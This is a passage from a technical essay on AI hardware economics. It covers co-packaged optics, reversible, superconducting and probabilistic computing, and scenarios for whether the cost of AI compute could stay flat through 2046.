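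The power that co-packaged optics save over plug-in optics grows with bandwidth. The chips in a Blackwell rack exchange about 130 terabytes per second over copper, according to *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026). Plug-in optics would need about 26 kilowatts to carry that much data, nearly a third of what the rack's 72 GPUs draw. Co-packaged optics would need about 8 kilowatts. Nvidia plans more than 1,000 terabytes per second for Feynman, a later generation. At the same energy per bit, that would take 200 kilowatts with plug-in optics and 60 with co-packaged optics.

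### What has shipped

Shipments of co-packaged switches were still small in 2026. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that Nvidia had begun sending its Spectrum-X switch to selected partners and that Broadcom was shipping limited numbers of its Bailly switch. Nvidia's switch handles 400 terabits per second, and Broadcom's handles 51.2. Xu adds that Meta and other large cloud companies have tested Broadcom's switch in their data centers.

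Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware at a conference in 2025, according to *Building What Comes Next*, the company's own history. The hardware included the M1000, a base layer that sits under the chips and carries light between them, so connections can leave from anywhere beneath a chip instead of only from its edge. The M1000's total bandwidth is 114 terabits per second, about as much as eight Blackwell GPUs use for their links to each other.

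Manufacturing is the main constraint. An optical engine combines several kinds of parts, including modulators and sometimes lasers, and few suppliers can make one with good yields. The switches also compete with AI chips for advanced packaging. For these reasons, TrendForce expects large volumes only in 2027 and 2028. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) describes a compromise that places the optics close to the chip's package but not inside it. Analysts expect this version to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

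### What optical links save in a cluster

The direct saving from co-packaged optics is modest. Suppose that each GPU's share of the network between racks includes six transceivers, each of which draws 30 watts and costs $1,000. Cutting their power by 70% saves 126 watts per GPU, or 5% of the 2,500 watts that Nvidia's planned Rubin data center uses for each one. Over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saves about $550 of electricity. If co-packaged optics also halved the cost of the transceivers, the total saving would be about $3,550 per GPU, or 6% of the cost of a cluster at $60,000 per GPU. Where power is scarce, the 126 watts may be worth more than $550, because the owner could use the power to install about 5% more GPUs.

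Optical links could have a larger effect on how many chips can work together as one. Copper's short reach limits these groups to about one rack, and optical links would allow larger groups. The gain will probably be smaller than the near-doubling that Epoch AI's index shows between groups of 8 and 72 chips, except for models too large to run well on a single rack.

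## Reversible, superconducting and probabilistic computers

An ordinary chip runs at room temperature or above and turns the energy of every switch into heat. A chip that ran colder or recovered some of that energy could get below the energy limits of ordinary CMOS. The measured gains are still small. In 2025, a reversible test chip from Vaire Computing, a London start-up, used about 30% less energy for an addition than the same kind of circuit powered in the usual way. Most estimates of larger savings from reversible, superconducting and probabilistic chips come from simulations and projections.

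### Recovering the charge

An AND gate erases information, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate outputs enough bits to recover its inputs, so the Landauer limit does not apply to it. The chip can clear the extra bits without erasing information by copying the answer and then running the calculation backwards.

Ordinary gates use more than a thousand times the Landauer limit, so avoiding erasure saves little by itself. The larger benefit is that a reversible circuit can recover the charge on its wires. An ordinary gate connects a wire of capacitance C straight to a fixed voltage V, which turns ½CV² into heat. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time *t*, so that a steady current of CV ÷ t flows through the resistance R:

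heat = current² × R × t = (CV ÷ t)² × R × t = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

RC is roughly the time the wire takes to charge when the gate connects it suddenly. The circuit loses 0.5 CV² when it charges the wire this way, 0.1 CV² if it takes 10 times as long, and 0.01 CV² if it takes 100 times as long.

To take the charge back, the supply has to be at the same voltage as the wire when the two connect, or current will rush between them. Matching the voltages requires a record of whether the wire is charged, so the circuit can't do it after erasing that bit.

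Leakage limits the savings, because a slower switch has more time to leak. The total loss is lowest when leakage and charging losses are equal.

### When saving energy costs more

Slowing a chip down means buying more chips to do the same work. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley, quoted by FirstPrinciples, gives the example of halving the clock speed, which cuts a chip's power to a quarter. Two slow chips then match one fast chip at half the power. In general, if the chips run *s* times slower:

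total cost = hardware × s + electricity ÷ s

The table assumes that a reversible chip at full speed would use as much energy as an ordinary one, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years.

| Hardware the buyer has to multiply | Ordinary chip at full speed | Reversible, half speed | Reversible, one-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at its 2025 price ($26,000) | $29,070 | $53,500 | $260,300 |
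| B200 logic dies at cost ($940) | $6,200 | $4,510 | $9,930 |
| The same dies with twice the circuitry ($1,880) | $6,200 | $6,390 | $19,330 |

At current chip prices, running reversible circuits slowly nearly doubles the total cost. This saves money only if chips sell for about what they cost to make and the reversible circuits are nearly as compact as ordinary ones. They probably won't be that compact, since Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) report that adiabatic logic typically needs considerably more circuitry.

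### Frank's projections

Michael Frank built reversible test chips at MIT in the 1990s, later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, and joined Vaire in 2024. At Sandia, Frank and Edwards modelled adiabatic circuits using transistors from the industry's roadmap for 2022 to 2037. At a fixed power, these circuits did up to about 100 times as much switching as ordinary CMOS at its best voltage, and about 400 times as much as ordinary CMOS at the same voltage, 0.245 volts. These preliminary figures leave out leakage through the gates and the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs.

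Adiabatic chips gain the most over ordinary chips when they use very little power. Ordinary throughput rises in proportion to power, but adiabatic throughput rises only with the square root of power, because faster switching wastes more energy. With transistors from 2022 at their normal voltage, the largest gain was 21-fold, at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. Blackwell's logic draws about 75 watts per square centimetre, or 420 times as much. If the square-root rule holds that far, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 20 and almost disappears.

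Frank and Edwards propose stacking many layers of cool, slow logic to make up for the lost speed. That would help with heat, but each layer adds to the manufacturing cost.

### What Vaire measured

A reversible chip also needs a power supply that can take energy back. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025), the MIT chips of the 1990s recovered energy within the circuit but lost it in the external supply. Frank's solution is a resonator, which passes energy back and forth between coils and capacitors. In a simulation with a simple load, it lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle.

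Vaire put a resonator and reversible logic on one chip, Ice River, and tested it in August 2025. The chip uses an old 22-nanometre process and runs at 500 megahertz. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports how much less energy the resonator used than a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly:

| Circuit | Standard driver's energy ÷ resonator's energy | Energy saved |
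|---|---|---|
| Array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

The adder result agrees with the energy saving of around 30% reported in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Simulations had predicted 50%, according to Clarke in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

The comparison includes losses in the resonator, which the MIT experiments could not avoid. But it doesn't show that Ice River beats the best ordinary adder. Earley told Clarke that Vaire had kept the logic simple and unoptimized, and would aim for competitive power, speed and area with its second chip. For now, the adder's 1.41-fold gain is about what ordinary chips get from halving transistor area.

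Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In AI chips, memory would still limit the energy savings. HBM can use nearly a quarter of Rubin's power, so even logic that used no energy would reduce the total only about fourfold.

### Superconducting logic

A superconductor has no electrical resistance when it is cold enough. In a Josephson junction, a thin barrier separates two pieces of superconductor. Current crosses the barrier without loss up to a critical value, above which the junction gives off a voltage pulse. Circuits use these pulses as bits and store them as magnetic flux in superconducting rings. A pulse takes about 2 × 10^-20 joules, according to Imec's *The need for sustainable hardware*. The smallest gate on a recent CMOS process uses 250 times as much.

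The chip has to stay at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), and pumping heat from there to a room at 300 kelvin takes work:

minimum work per joule removed = (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules

Real refrigerators use much more energy for each joule of heat they remove. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) gives just under 400 joules for the best large systems and about 1,000 for typical laboratory ones. The small cooler in *Cooling power analysis of a small scale 4 K pulse tube cryocooler* (2023) uses 1,300 watts to remove 0.24 watts of heat, or about 5,400 joules per joule removed.

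If cooling takes 400 joules for each joule of heat removed, a junction's pulse uses 8 × 10^-18 joules in total, more than the smallest CMOS gate uses to switch. The advantage of superconducting chips must therefore come from their wires, which lose almost no energy. An ordinary chip uses about three times as much energy per switch to charge its wires as the cooled junction uses in total.

Cooling cannot get around the Landauer limit either. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but even with an ideal refrigerator, each joule dissipated at 4 kelvin requires 75 joules in total. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit for its temperature. With a refrigerator that needs 400 joules to remove each joule of heat, the bit would use about 27 times the room-temperature limit,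 and its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips would shrink to about 2,500-fold.

### Imec's shoebox

Imec has designed a superconducting computer the size of a shoebox that would do 2 × 10^19 sixteen-bit operations per second, about as many as 20,000 H100s. It would release 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature, which Imec counts as 500 kilowatts at room temperature. How it compares with Rubin depends on the refrigerator:

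| Joules of work per joule of heat removed | Operations per joule | Compared with Rubin at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (ideal) | 2.7 × 10^14 | 155 times |
| 400 (best large systems) | 5.0 × 10^13 | 29 times |
| 500 (Imec's assumption) | 4.0 × 10^13 | 23 times |
| 1,000 (typical laboratory) | 2.0 × 10^13 | 12 times |
| 5,400 (small cooler) | 3.7 × 10^12 | 2 times |

Rubin is relatively inefficient at 16 bits. Imec expects its design to run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which would make it about 11 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits.

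The target of 1 kilowatt leaves little power for anything except arithmetic. One multiplication and addition takes about 8,000 junctions, according to Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*. Herr, Herr and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²*, give 2.87 × 10^-20 joules per junction. In their practical case, 21% of the junctions switch in each cycle, and 65% of the power supplied reaches them:

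energy per operation = 8,000 × 0.21 × 2.87 × 10^-20 ÷ 0.65 ÷ 2 = 3.7 × 10^-17 joules

The whole computer is supposed to use 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so arithmetic would take about three-quarters of the power, compared with about a fifth on an H100. Superconducting wires would considerably reduce the power used for everything else, but Kundu and colleagues leave a detailed breakdown for later work.

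### Density and memory

Imec aims for 4 million junctions per square millimetre, compared with about 170 million transistors per square millimetre on a 5-nanometre CMOS chip. A clock speed of 30 gigahertz would make up for much of the difference. But according to Herr and colleagues, earlier superconducting circuits never exceeded 10,000 junctions per square millimetre, so the target is a 400-fold improvement. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes another approach, which would raise density about a hundredfold by leaving out the inductors that take up much of the area.

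Memory is a harder problem because a superconducting memory cell takes up 1.86 square micrometres, 89 times the area of an SRAM cell. The 4.2 gigabytes of shared cache in Kundu and colleagues' design would take up about 105,000 square millimetres, or one and a half wafers. The same capacity of HBM costs about $67.

The design therefore keeps its main memory in ordinary DRAM at 77 kelvin and sends the data to the colder chips. Kundu and colleagues project that 64 superconducting processors would run language models 9 to 11 times as fast as 64 H100s, but they assume that each processor gets 16 terabytes per second from memory, 34 times what their baseline design provides. In their model, cutting the bandwidth from 32 terabytes per second to 0.5 makes an answer take 17 times as long, which would eliminate the speedup. Even the baseline may be too high, because the wires they list would carry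 30 terabits per second, an eighth of the 30 terabytes per second they give for the link.

More wires would also let in more heat. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a presentation for the US defence research agency DARPA, Joshi (2025) warns that heat leaking in through the connections limits the power left for cold computing.

### How far the hardware has got

Imec has made the main parts of a superconducting computer but not a complete one. *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026) reports working junctions, capacitors and three layers of wiring. Imec plans five to seven layers by 2030, but the shoebox design assumes 16.

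Magnetic flux can also get trapped in the chip as it cools, so a circuit may behave differently each time it is cooled. In Herr and colleagues' tests, small holes in a superconducting film captured the stray flux in all 15 cooling cycles. The newsletter fafi25 reports that Imec showed working structures of this kind at a conference in 2025.

Researchers have combined superconducting and adiabatic logic in a 4-bit processor that uses 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction. Its makers estimate that it is 80 times as efficient as the best semiconductor chips, even counting the energy used for cooling, according to eeNews Europe's *First supercooled superconducting 4bit processor is most power efficient*. But Herr and colleagues note that a processor of this type ran at only 100 kilohertz, though some of its parts reached 2.5 gigahertz.

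Imec researchers Anna and Quentin Herr helped found Snowcap Compute, which expects its chips to deliver 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, after accounting for the energy used in cooling. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that the company planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later.

Even if Imec's design works, it would save only a limited amount on electricity. The 20,000 H100s it would replace cost about $525 million and use about $62 million of electricity in five years, while Imec's design would use about $2 million. It would improve price-performance much more if its chips, memory and refrigerator were also cheaper than the GPUs.

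A simpler alternative is to cool ordinary CMOS chips with liquid nitrogen to 77 kelvin, where they work better. In Joshi's example, a 45-fold gain in efficiency would cut a data center's power use from 5 megawatts to 111 kilowatts, but the nitrogen would cost $4.4 million a year, as much as the electricity for the original data center. With a tenfold gain, the nitrogen would cost about $20 million a year.

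### Chips that compute with noise

Ordinary chips spend extra energy to stop thermal noise from flipping their bits. A probabilistic chip lets some bits flip and uses them to draw random samples. Extropic, an American start-up, builds cells that switch between 0 and 1 at random, with odds that depend on an input:

probability of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input))

An input of 0 gives a cell a 50% chance of being 1, and an input of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Each cell's input is a weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so cells with a positive weight between them tend to take the same value. As the cells keep updating, the grid takes on some patterns more often than others. Training adjusts the weights until the common patterns resemble the training data.

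One such grid can get stuck in a single pattern for a long time. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Extropic's researchers therefore used a chain of grids, each of which removes some of the noise from an image. They estimated that this would match conventional image generators running on a GPU while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

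That comparison used a simulated chip and tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing. The researchers did measure a random-bit generator made from ordinary transistors, which used about 3.5 × 10^-16 joules per bit. This is very little for a working circuit, but about 120,000 times the Landauer limit.

The result does not carry over to today's language models, which do very little sampling. For each token, they do billions of operations to calculate probabilities and then make one random choice, so eliminating the work of that choice would barely reduce the total. To benefit, developers would have to replace these models with ones built around sampling, which have not yet shown the same advantage on large tasks.

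Normal Computing, another American start-up, uses thermal noise to do linear algebra. If a circuit's energy is ½ax² when its voltage is *x*, the noise makes the voltage fluctuate with variance kT ÷ a, so measuring the variance gives 1 ÷ a. With several connected circuits, measuring how their voltages vary together gives the inverse of a whole matrix.

The company's researchers tested this on a board of eight connected circuits, described in *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (2025). The board drew random samples and inverted small matrices. The advantage over GPUs is only a projection, and it applies to much larger machines.

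Accuracy takes time, because the error in a measured variance is about √(2 ÷ number of samples). An error of 1% needs 20,000 independent samples, and 0.1% needs 2 million. Language models mostly multiply matrices and rarely invert them. In August 2025, Normal Computing announced that it had finished designing a silicon chip, CN101, and was aiming for up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on suitable tasks.

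## Could the cost of AI compute stay fixed for decades?

If transistors never improved again, computation could still become about ten times cheaper, mainly through lower profit margins, longer use of each chip and better design. After that, its cost might stay flat. The likelihood of this matters for an argument about what a slowdown in AI could achieve.

### The stall argument

A scaling stall is a long period in which the compute behind the largest AI systems stops growing quickly. It could begin because developers run out of money or because governments order a pause. According to the stall argument, this would postpone dangerous AI systems without preventing them, because cheaper hardware would keep bringing larger training runs within reach. Suppose that training such a system takes 100 times as much computation as anyone can afford. With a constant budget, developers would have to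 wait:

years = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of computation per dollar)

At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, the price-performance of AI chips would improve 100-fold in about 11.5 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.49). If computation stopped getting cheaper, it would never reach that level.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov calculates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, from about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to 400,000 or more Blackwell chips at one site in 2026. Most of that growth came from higher spending. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year.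 By his figures, computing power grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. He adds that the second increase would also achieve less, because developers will have run out of new human-written text to train on.

The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, makes a political version of the argument in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI*. The group expects AI to disrupt society radically even if progress slows from the pace of 2023 and 2024.

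A deliberate pause raises a similar problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while compute keeps growing. The lab resumes with more compute than it had before, and then passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. With a constant budget and 49% annual growth in price-performance, a two-year pause would leave the lab with 2.2 times as much compute. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the lab would not catch up in this way.

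Critics of the argument doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper. Benjamin Todd, commenting on Nesov's post, suggested that hardware improves only because companies spend more and more on research. If total spending on chips levelled off, he would expect the gains to drop to near zero. Others expect physical limits to end the gains. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* (2020) predicted a slowdown once chips approach the Landauer limit, and Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), argues from "the physical reality of computation".

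No stall had begun by November 2026, but growth had slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth is likely to slow further, because larger projects take longer to build and investors unsure of their returns will want to see what one project earns before paying for the next. *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of an economic model of AI progress, estimates that the present pace can last only until about 2030, when each leading company's spending would approach $1 trillion.

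### How much growth hardware would supply

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Growth factors multiply, so we have to compare their logarithms:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.25

Hardware therefore supplied about a quarter of the growth. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow about a quarter as fast as it does now. The wait for a larger training run then depends heavily on how fast hardware improves:

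| Yearly growth in computation per dollar | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 2,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (trend since 2023) | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| 40% (Nesov's assumption) | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| 10% (same as logic density on Imec's roadmap) | 24 | 48 | 80 |

At 10% a year, the stall argument is still formally correct, but the postponement is much longer, at 48 or 80 years instead of 12 or 19.

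Slower compute growth would probably slow the growth of AI's abilities too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is about the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. This length, called the time horizon, is measured by how long the tasks take a person, and it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew a quarter as fast, the model's doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to 28.

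Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in training method. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, though they don't consider this decisive. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research without more compute. Its forecasts assume that computation per dollar keeps improving at its past rate, so they can't be used to judge whether it will.

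### Energy headroom and price headroom

The 200-fold headroom in the energy efficiency of ordinary chips seems to suggest when progress will end. The headroom amounts to 7.6 doublings. If efficiency doubled every 1.7 years, as price-performance has recently, it would last 13 years. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPUs in general, it would last 21 years.

We can't infer from either number how far prices can fall, because chips cost much more than the electricity they use. If an H100 were 200 times as energy-efficient at the same price and speed, the chip and its electricity would cost about $26,015 over five years instead of $29,070, about a tenth less. Chips could also get several times cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient.

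Energy makes up a growing share of the cost of computation when chips' price-performance improves faster than their energy efficiency. If price-performance kept growing by 49% a year and efficiency by 29% (a doubling every 2.7 years), electricity would cost as much as the chips after about 15 years. After that, computation could not get much cheaper unless efficiency improved faster.

### Three scenarios for 2046

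To see what could happen over 20 years, take an Nvidia B200 that costs $32,000, draws 1,200 watts and runs for five years with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It costs $6,400 a year for the chip and about $1,050 for electricity. The cost of the same amount of computation in 2046 is then:

yearly cost = (chip price ÷ years of use ÷ speed gain + $1,050 ÷ efficiency gain) ÷ design gain

The speed and efficiency gains come from better transistors or a new technology, and the design gain from better circuits, models and software.

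In all three scenarios, competition cuts Nvidia's price to a third, which would still cover its costs. The design gain is a factor of 3.3, the product of 2 from models with more zeros to skip, 1.1 from removing the remaining instruction overhead, and 1.5 from software that keeps the arithmetic units fully busy.

In the first scenario, transistors never improve again, and owners keep each chip for eight years because nothing much better is available. In the second, manufacturers deliver Imec's roadmap to 2038 and then stop. Chips become 3.2 times faster, in proportion to logic density, and use half as much energy per operation. In the third, a new technology also makes hardware ten times faster for its price and ten times more efficient than the roadmap's chips. Owners go back to replacing chips after five years because the new ones are much better.

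| | Frozen transistors | Roadmap delivered | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $10,700 | $10,700 | $10,700 |
| Years of use | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Speed gain | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Efficiency gain | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Design gain | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Computation per dollar (2026 = 1) | 10 | 26 | 210 |
| Average growth per year | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Years to gain as much at 49% a year | 6 | 8 | 13 |

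None of the scenarios matches the current trend, which would multiply computation per dollar by about 2,900 in 20 years. Nesov's growth rate of 40% a year would multiply it by about 840.

The roadmap total is probably somewhat high because it depends on SRAM shrinking as fast as logic and memory bandwidth growing as fast as computing speed. If SRAM doesn't shrink and overall density rises only 1.85-fold, the total drops from 26 to 20. Memory is a bigger problem for the new technology. HBM bandwidth can rise only about 4.3-fold before the memory alone would use as much power as Rubin does now, so chips 32 times faster would also need a much better way to access data. All three totals leave out servers, networks and buildings, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

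The new technology also has to be cheap. If its chips were ten times more efficient than the roadmap's but no faster for their price, the total with eight years of use would be about 52, only twice the roadmap's. Imec's design for a superconducting computer would meet the energy target, but nobody has shown that it would be cheap to build.

### What flat costs would require

For computation to cost the same in 2046 as it does now, buyers would have to miss out on all of these gains, or other costs would have to cancel them. Nvidia would have to keep charging about five times what its chips cost to make, in a market that had stopped growing, while Google, Amazon, AMD and OpenAI offered or built alternatives. Designers would have to fail to find better circuits, and owners would have to keep discarding working chips after five years.

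Rising costs elsewhere are unlikely to cancel a tenfold gain. Even if memory prices tripled, AI chips would cost only about a third more. If electricity prices tripled, the yearly cost of the B200 would rise by 28%.

Shorter periods without progress are quite possible. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and the memory shortage of 2026 raised costs. A war or disaster that shut TSMC's factories could make chips more expensive for years, but costs would stay high for decades only if nobody could rebuild the lost capacity.

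More plausibly, costs could fall for a while and then level off. If transistors stopped improving, and competition, better design and longer use of chips had delivered their gains by 2036, computation could stay at about a tenth of today's cost from then on. A developer that needed five times as much compute as it can afford today could then buy it, but one that needed 100 times as much would still need a bigger budget or better algorithms.

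### Cotra's hardware forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a draft report forecasting when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation this would take, partly from comparisons with the human brain, and projected how much developers could buy. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. At that rate, the fall would last about 50 years.

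Her 2022 forecast of the level of price-performance has held up well. She predicted 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar for 2025, and a B200 that runs for three years at half its peak 16-bit speed does about 3.3 × 10^18 per dollar of its price. The match is this close partly by luck, because the result depends on how long the chip runs and the calculation leaves out the price of the server.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The superforecasters expected 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar in 2024. On the same assumptions, an H100 performs more than twice as many. Part of the gap between the forecasts and Cotra's figures arises because the tournament asked about retail prices at launch, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third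 to a half of the retail price.

The superforecasters also expected slower progress, with prices halving every 4.1 years. Over 20 years, their rate makes computation 29 times cheaper, and Cotra's makes it 256 times cheaper. These are close to the totals for the roadmap scenario (26) and the new-technology scenario (210). This fits Hadshar's explanation that the long-run disagreement is mostly about whether something like optical computing will bring prices down. Cotra expected new technologies to help because progress in computing had already continued through several changes of hardware. However, she called these the least robust numbers in her report and trusted them even less for the years after 2040.

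So far, prices have fallen faster than either forecast, halving every 1.7 years since 2023, but the forecasts run for decades.

The critic Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that this hardly mattered, because AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. Cotra's estimates of hardware prices and spending were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. They improved by about 200% a year, which made her forecast dates much too late.

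### Pessimists and optimists

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* put the switching energy of a 2020 transistor at 1,175 times the Landauer limit. It predicted that chips would reach the limit in about 20 years, or in 10 if losses from wires and other sources set a higher minimum. At the limit, developers could train a model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, but they would need better algorithms to go further.

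Developers have already gone further. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, mostly because developers spent more. The post's own figures show that electricity was too small a part of the cost to stop them. Training GPT-3 would have cost about $5 million at market prices, including only $350,000 for electricity.

The post also treated the limit for one transistor as if it applied to a whole chip. For GPT-3, it assumed that a 300-watt V100 does 7 × 10^12 operations per second. An H100 at half its peak 16-bit speed does 30 times as many operations per joule. Most of that gain came from matrix circuits and numbers with fewer bits, rather than from transistors getting closer to the Landauer limit. A reader of the post had noticed the gap between transistors and chips. He estimated that a games console used the energy of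 about ten billion bit erasures for each operation, and that transistors accounted for a factor of only about a thousand.

The prediction of a limit in 2030 to 2040 may still be roughly right for transistors alone, since Frank and Edwards expect only about a tenfold improvement in ordinary devices.

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* (2021) took 10^22 operations per euro as the physical limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Ho and colleagues' limit for 16-bit arithmetic on conventional chips is about 10^22 operations per dollar of electricity. The paper's figure is therefore more plausible for conventional chips than one reader suggested, who replied that it relied on current technology and gave it less than a 1% chance of holding. But 4-bit arithmetic raises Ho and colleagues' limit to 1.7 × 10^23, and their limit doesn't apply to other kinds of hardware.

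The price-performance of AI chips roughly doubled in 2025. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites a statement that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end by around that year.

Optimists have been right that energy supply would not soon halt the growth of AI. In a 2021 discussion of *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Veedrac argued that even 100,000 wafer-sized processors would need only about as much power as the largest solar farms then produced. One reader replied that this ended one of his hopes "for the price of compute reaching a floor". The largest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt data center in about two years. But Veedrac was discussing how much hardware the world can run, and a constant budget would still limit how much anyone could buy.

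The debate has recently turned to memory and software. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers argued that moving data between memory and processors limits progress. Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered that developers still leave a lot of performance unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports that he expects the next tenfold gain to come from designing software and hardware together, a kind of optimization the company sells. Epoch AI's measurements support a smaller gain from software alone, at most about 3.3-fold. The rest would have to come from new hardware or changes to the models.

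### Would a stall also stop chip research?

Todd's objection has good historical support. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, while progress per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

Their estimates also suggest that constant research would slow progress without stopping it. Each 1% increase in density made further research about 0.2% less productive. If that relationship continues and the number of researchers stays the same:

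density after *t* years = (1 + 0.2 × initial growth rate × *t*)^5

If density growth started at the roadmap's rate of about 10% a year and then slowed, density would rise 5-fold in 20 years, compared with 6.7-fold if growth stayed at 10%. Progress could fall to near zero only if companies cut research deeply or the remaining problems were much harder than past ones.

A stall might reduce profits long before it forced companies to cut research. If its gross margin stayed the same, Nvidia could lose almost 90% of its revenue and still cover its operating expenses, including research. It could not do so if it also cut its prices to a third of their current level, however, and investors might demand cuts to research well before the profits were gone.

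Other industries use most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and they would also keep paying for better transistors. Memory research depends more on AI, which accounts for nearly all of the world's HBM purchases. A stall could therefore slow improvements in memory bandwidth more than improvements in logic.

Lower margins shorten the stall, but only once. Nesov estimates that removing them could cut the cost of a whole training system by at most about 60%. That would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years that his second 2,000-fold increase takes. If margins fall before 2030, the gain will already be part of the rapid growth before the stall.

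New manufacturing technology takes so long to reach production that most of what factories will use in 2046 probably exists in some laboratory now. Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese company NTT projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. ASML shipped its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chip makers began mass production with them around 2019, more than 30 years after the first images. On that schedule, a technology would need to have begun by the mid-2010s to be in production by 2046. Work on stacked transistors, atom-thin channels and reversible logic had all begun by then.

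AI could shorten the schedule. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting better chips help train better AI. Early results were useful but modest. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, had made an important matrix routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It had also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AI models have become much more capable since then, and chip designers would still have them if progress in compute stalled.

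Design and simulation should benefit most from AI, because a computer can check the results quickly. Manufacturing research has to wait for physical tests. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to go through a factory, so researchers who need each result before they plan the next test get about four attempts a year. AI can help them choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it can't eliminate the time needed to develop a chemical process or build a factory.

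### Why fixed chip prices would not fix the price of AI

The amount of computation developers need to build AI with a given ability keeps falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the price of a given ability, measured by test score, fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated what it cost to run many models on a test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They based the estimate only on models that were the cheapest for their score or the best for their price when they came out.

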